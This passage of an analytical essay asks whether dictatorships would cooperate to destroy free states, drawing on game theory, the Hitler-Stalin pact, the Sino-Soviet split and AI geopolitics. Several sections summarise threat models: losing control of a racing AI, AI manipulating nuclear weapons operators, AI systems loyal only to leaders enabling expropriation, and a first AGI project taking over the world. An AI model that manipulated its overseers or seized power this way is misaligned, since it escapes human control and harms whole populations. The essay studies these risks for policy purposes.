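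AI could also make a free state less valuable to the regimes. According to *AGI and the structural foundations of democracy and the rule-based international order* (2026), a country with an overwhelming lead in AGI would benefit less from trade because other countries would lose their comparative advantages. In the original case, with a loss of 3 and a cost of 4, joint action becomes worthwhile once the free state is worth less than 1 to each regime. But a country can gain by trading with a partner that is worse at making everything, provided that the partner's disadvantage is smaller for some goods than for others. AGI might shrink the gains from trade without eliminating them, particularly for minerals and other goods that software can't produce.

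A free state's value as an ally might hold up better. Forethought advises middle powers such as Britain, Japan and South Korea to exploit the United States' need for their help to beat China in AI. Rival unfree powers would have a similar reason to seek such help, and a middle power would be worth more as an ally the closer their competition was.

### Trusting a partner

When ending the free state costs 4 and each regime would gain only 3, neither can sit back and hope that the other will do it alone. Each regime's difficulty is that it doesn't know whether its partner will turn up. Suppose the attack fails unless both take part, and a regime that attacks alone wastes the 2 it has spent. A ruler who is sure of his partner should attack, because he gains 1. If he thinks his partner will hang back, he should stay at home. Game theorists call this an assurance problem. If p is the chance that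 the partner takes part, attacking is worthwhile when

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 2 > 0

so he has to be more than two-thirds sure. In the case where AI has reduced both the loss and the cost, he gains 0.25 if his partner joins him and wastes 0.75 if not, so he has to be more than three-quarters sure. Cheaper conquest makes the plan profitable again in that case, but it requires more trust than before, because there is less to gain relative to what each side risks.

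Free riding appears when one regime could end the free state alone. If each regime lost only 1 by acting and still lost 3 if the free state survived, either would gain 2 by acting and 3 by letting the other act. Both might wait for years. Having more regimes can have the same effect. If ten regimes each lost 3 and any two of them could end the free state, every ruler would like to be one of the eight who stayed out.

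Promises help more with the assurance problem than with free riding, because someone who believes his partner will join the attack has no reason to break his own promise, while a free rider would still prefer to break his. But even in the assurance problem, the invented loss of 2 may be far too small, because a dictator who sends his army abroad has to worry about what his partner's army will do while his own is away.

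### Hitler, Stalin and Mao

In August 1939 Germany and the Soviet Union signed a non-aggression pact with a secret protocol that divided much of eastern Europe between them. The pact spared Hitler a war on two fronts. Between April and June 1940 his armies overran Denmark, Norway, the Netherlands, Belgium, Luxembourg and France, all of them democracies, while the Soviet Union sold Germany oil and grain. Stalin had already attacked democratic Finland. The Soviet secret police also handed over to Germany German communists who had taken refuge in Moscow. One of them, Margarete Buber-Neumann, went from a Soviet labour camp to the Nazi camp at Ravensbrück.

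So two totalitarian states have cooperated in a way that destroyed free ones, but fear of the free example explains little of that cooperation. Poland and the three Baltic states, which were also victims of the pact, had authoritarian governments. Hitler never invaded Switzerland, although its example should have worried him because it was free, prosperous and mostly German-speaking. His staff drew up invasion plans, but the mountains would have made an invasion difficult, and Swiss banks, factories and railway tunnels were useful to Germany. In the illustration's terms, C and V were both high.

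Germany and the Soviet Union soon fell out. In November 1940 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, went to Berlin, where his hosts suggested that the Soviet Union might take a share of the British Empire. Molotov kept asking what German troops were doing in Finland and Romania. The following month Hitler ordered preparations for an invasion of the Soviet Union, which he launched in June 1941. Three weeks later the Soviet Union signed an agreement with Britain, which was still unconquered and whose help it now needed.

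Orwell was probably thinking of the alliance of Germany, Italy and Japan when he wrote about several Fascisms. The three countries fought the same free countries, but mostly in separate wars for separate territory. Japan signed a neutrality pact with the Soviet Union two months before Germany invaded the Soviet Union, and kept to it until the Soviet Union attacked Japan in August 1945.

China and the Soviet Union shared an official ideology, an American enemy and, from 1950, a treaty of alliance, which should have made cooperation easier. But in 1956 Khrushchev denounced Stalin and the cult around him, and that September the Chinese party removed Mao Zedong Thought from its constitution. Mao came to regard the Soviet Union as a warning of what could happen to China after his death. During the Cultural Revolution his supporters called Liu Shaoqi, the head of state whom they had overthrown,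 "China's Khrushchev". The example that threatened Mao was a dictatorship that had become slightly milder, so he would still have faced it if every free society had been eliminated.

Khrushchev withdrew about 1,400 Soviet experts from China in 1960. In March 1969 the two communist powers fought on a disputed island in the Ussuri river, and dozens of soldiers died. That August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official over lunch how the United States, the strongest free state, would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear installations.

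Mao had also asked four of his marshals to study the international situation, and they concluded that the Soviet Union threatened China more than the United States did. In February 1972 he received Richard Nixon in Beijing, while the Cultural Revolution was still going on and China was still totalitarian. Nixon told Mao that what mattered was a country's policy towards the rest of the world, not its internal political philosophy. By the early 1980s China was letting the Americans monitor Soviet missile tests from stations in Xinjiang.

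Mao was prepared to work with the United States, a free country, because he was more afraid of the Soviet Union, a totalitarian one. The choice was easier because very few Chinese people could see how Americans lived. A ruler whose subjects knew more about America might have been more reluctant, but one whose police used AI to suppress any unrest could worry as little as Mao did about working with a free country.

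In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), the political scientist Stephen Walt argued that ideologies which require all believers to follow a single leadership tend to divide the states that hold them. Mao and Khrushchev could not both lead world communism, whereas a king can accept another king's rule in his own country. Walt's argument fits Arendt's view of movements that must rule everywhere. It applies less well to modern dictators with no universal ideology, who might find it easier to leave each other alone.

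Russia and China have repaired their relations since the 1980s, and in February 2022 their presidents declared a friendship without limits. China has bought Russian oil and sold Russia electronics during the war in Ukraine, but it has not sent its army, and the two have no mutual defence treaty. They are also partners in large part because the United States and its allies are strong. If those countries became much weaker, Russia and China would need each other less and have more reason to worry about their long common border.

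### Agreements that AI could enforce

Hitler's promises to Stalin were worthless because nobody could enforce them, but AI might make such promises believable. *Freeing Thucydides*, an openly speculative essay, develops an idea from the AI-safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. There is nearly always some agreement that rival states would both prefer to war, but they can't trust each other to keep it, and they hide from each other the information they would need to find it. The essay suggests giving weapons to an AI system that will reliably follow agreed rules. Each side's AI could help train and inspect this system, and the states could hold it jointly. Small agreements might then lead to bigger ones until the states had hardly any independent military power left.

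The essay also describes how this could go badly. If the AI systems were loyal to political leaders rather than to their countries, the leaders of the major powers "could simply expropriate everyone else" and make the result permanent. This is the closest recent writing comes to the collusion argument, although these leaders would want resources and power and would not particularly fear a free example. An elected president whose AI obeyed only him could also join in, and his own country would then be one of the free societies that disappeared.

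Finnveden and colleagues likewise think that disagreement between powerful states is a much bigger obstacle to lasting institutions than cost, and that AI might overcome it. States with different aims could build an AI to represent a compromise between them and give it the military power to enforce that compromise.

This would solve the assurance problem in the illustration, since p would be close to 1. But it is less clear how the regimes would get that far, because a totalitarian ruler would have to give real power to a machine that could act against him and let a rival's experts examine it. Those experts might find weaknesses that also existed in his secret police's software. *Freeing Thucydides* replies that trust need only be good enough to make the agreement better than the alternative, and that leaders will already rely on AI to run their armies by then. One reader objected that the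 same rising stakes could make uncertainty intolerable and lead to war before anyone reached an agreement.

Enforceable promises would also help free states. If AI can enforce agreements between two dictators, it can enforce one between a dictator and a democracy. A free country might promise to stop funding exiles in exchange for a guarantee of its independence. The agreement would cover subversion but not the country's example, since it couldn't promise to be less attractive to the dictator's subjects. Whether dictators preferred this bargain to conquest would depend on how strong the free country was when they negotiated.

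### The help each method needs

Suppressing a free society usually takes the most cooperation, unless one power can do it alone, as China did in Hong Kong. The partners have to agree on when to act, share the burden, and then divide the conquered country without fighting over it.

Co-opting a free state takes less cooperation among regimes, because access to a single large market may be enough to make foreign companies or governments keep quiet. But other dictatorships can weaken the pressure by trading with the target. In 2020, after the Australian government called for an inquiry into the origins of COVID-19, China imposed heavy tariffs on Australian barley. Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy, bought much of the barley instead. A coalition could prevent such trade, but its members would be tempted to cheat because they would be giving up a chance to buy cheaply.

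Isolation requires the least help from other governments. A regime can censor the internet and guard its borders by itself, but it relies on its neighbours not to let its people through. China sends back North Koreans who cross the border, and East Germany's isolation broke down in 1989 when Hungary stopped cooperating. Like the return of exiles, this cooperation is a simple arrangement between two governments. AI should make isolation still easier, so most regimes that fear the example of a free society have a less demanding option than joining a war against it.

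The three methods can also reinforce each other. A coalition of censors could share lists of banned material and software for finding it, and copying the software would cost almost nothing. Free riding would matter little, because one member's use of these tools wouldn't leave less for the others. If unfree regimes do cooperate in response to the example of free societies, they would probably start by sharing the tools of isolation.

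### How free states could defend themselves

Nuclear weapons undermine the idea that regimes can share the burden of attacking a free state. Two regimes can split the expense of an army, but a nuclear-armed target could retaliate against both, and each would suffer the full damage. In the original illustration, each partner gains 1. Even a 1 per cent chance of retaliation that inflicted a loss of 100 on each would reduce the expected gain to zero.

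In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, the former White House official Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment describe three ways to defeat a nuclear deterrent. An attacker could destroy all the weapons at once, disable the networks that carry the order to fire, or build missile defences good enough to stop whatever survived. AI might help with each. For instance, it could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites to find submarines.

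Winter-Levy thinks finding every missile submarine at once would still be extremely difficult. An attacker could not safely miss even one, because a single boat may carry as many as 200 warheads. The ocean is vast, seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided. States can also jam sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater speakers. He cites an analysis in which Tom Stefanick predicts that missile submarines will stay reliable for at least 20 years. Lalwani doubts that a president would trust an AI system to have located all of China's nuclear weapons. A dictator planning a first strike would have the same doubt.

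The number of submarines matters too. Britain keeps all of its nuclear weapons on submarines and normally has one on patrol, so an attacker would have to find the one at sea and destroy those in port. During the Cold War, the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, partly because the submarines had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic.

Pimpale (2026) is more worried, arguing in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a country with a large enough lead in AI could disarm a rival without suffering devastating retaliation. Amodei is also unsure that deterrence would survive. He imagines AI manipulating the people who operate nuclear weapons, or attacking the satellites that detect launches. He adds that propaganda and surveillance might allow a country to be taken over without any clear moment when a nuclear response would seem justified.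 Nuclear deterrence has not stopped governments from putting pressure on foreign critics, and it may not stop a slow takeover from within either.

Amodei therefore wants democracies to have AI at least as powerful as that of any autocracy, and to deny China advanced chips and the machines for making them. He heads a company that competes with Chinese developers, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. But free countries control much of the supply chain. Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the main supplier of the machines that print them. A coalition of dictators could lack the computing power it needed.

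This advantage will probably shrink as China builds its own industry. It also gives an aggressor a reason to want Taiwan that has nothing to do with its elections. Withholding chips is a better defence for the Netherlands, which no dictator can easily reach, than for Taiwan, a small island 160 kilometres from China.

Free states might also threaten to sabotage a rival's AI projects before they became dangerous. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think such threats could keep progress slow, but only while countries can see and damage what their rivals are building. The projects' security would have to keep out terrorists but not foreign spies. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war in this situation as high. Dictators could make the same threats against free states.

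Countries without nuclear weapons or a place in the chip industry have fewer options. One, which *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* calls "Vassal's Wager", is to ally with a superpower and hope that it wins. Even if their patron won, they would have no protection against it. A small democracy that allied with a larger one could therefore avoid conquest by dictators and still lose its independence to its ally.

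### Enemies that keep each other in power

In Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, the superstates help each other more as enemies than they could as allies. Amodei draws on this scenario and fears that several powers with equally good AI could divide the world into autocratic spheres. None could defeat the others, and the people in each would have no AI of their own to help them resist. The rulers would not need to trust each other, so the assurance problem would not arise.

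Dictators have often benefited from foreign enemies. The historian Chen Jian argues that Mao used the 1958 Taiwan Strait crisis to mobilize people for the Great Leap Forward. In 1969 the danger of war with the Soviet Union helped the Chinese government justify digging shelters and storing grain on a huge scale. Caplan's argument implies that a world government would be more likely to turn totalitarian, but a reader of his 2005 post on Econlib suggested that it would be less likely to, because a would-be despot would have no foreign enemy to use as an excuse.

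A regime that wants an enemy can use a free country or an unfree one. A free country may appeal to the regime's own subjects, but a weak and distant one may be a much safer enemy than a dictatorship with an army comparable to the regime's. The Cuban government has blamed its economic failures on the United States for decades, and it would have had trouble replacing that excuse.

Orwell's arrangement would also be hard to reach from a world that still contains free states. While free states exist, two hostile dictatorships each have a reason to court them, as Mao courted Nixon. Once the free states are gone, hostility could help both dictatorships justify their rule, provided neither gets far enough ahead to win. AI makes that balance doubtful, because a small lead might grow quickly. The rulers would have to keep innovating to survive, so they couldn't have the safe stagnation that Caplan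 expects of totalitarian states with no free competitors.

### Conquest for other reasons

Free states could disappear even if no ruler feared their example. Hitler and Stalin attacked free and unfree countries alike, which suggests that they wanted land, resources and military security. According to 80,000 Hours, governments made almost no open attempts to conquer large territories in the nearly 50 years before Russia invaded Ukraine, but a big lead in AI could make conquest attractive again. Such a lead might even make fighting unnecessary, because the weaker side would see that it had no chance.

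*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* predicts that the superpowers will race to build AI far better than people at almost everything, to gain an overwhelming advantage over everyone else. The race ends when one of them succeeds, they lose control of the AI, or a country that is falling behind attacks the one ahead. This shows why a ruler with a chance of winning everything might not want a partner. It isn't evidence that rival powers would refuse to collude, though, because the paper assumes from the start that they don't coordinate to prevent dangerous AI.

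Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first project to build AGI could come to rule the world. If the project improved its AGI very quickly, it might automate nearly the whole economy, disarm every other army without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building a competing system. Other countries could perhaps prevent this by threatening war or withholding parts needed for chips until the leading project shared its AI. Forethought considers the scenario plausible but doesn't claim that AI will improve fast enough to bring it about.

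An autocracy that won such a race could end freedom everywhere, even if it had no allies and did not care how free people lived. The example of free societies might still affect how it treated the countries it conquered. A ruler who felt completely secure could let a conquered country keep its elections and newspapers to avoid the effort of abolishing them, while one who still feared that his other subjects would compare their lives with life there would abolish them. But freedom that lasted only as long as a foreign ruler allowed it would give those subjects much less hope.

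The winner might equally be a democracy, since free countries currently lead in making advanced chips. Its own government could then become the main danger. Forethought would therefore prefer that several democratic governments jointly control the first AGI project, so that the others could resist if one turned authoritarian. It also wants countries outside the project to receive large benefits and credible assurances that they will keep their sovereignty, because a government that expected to lose its independence might steal the AI or bomb the data centres first.
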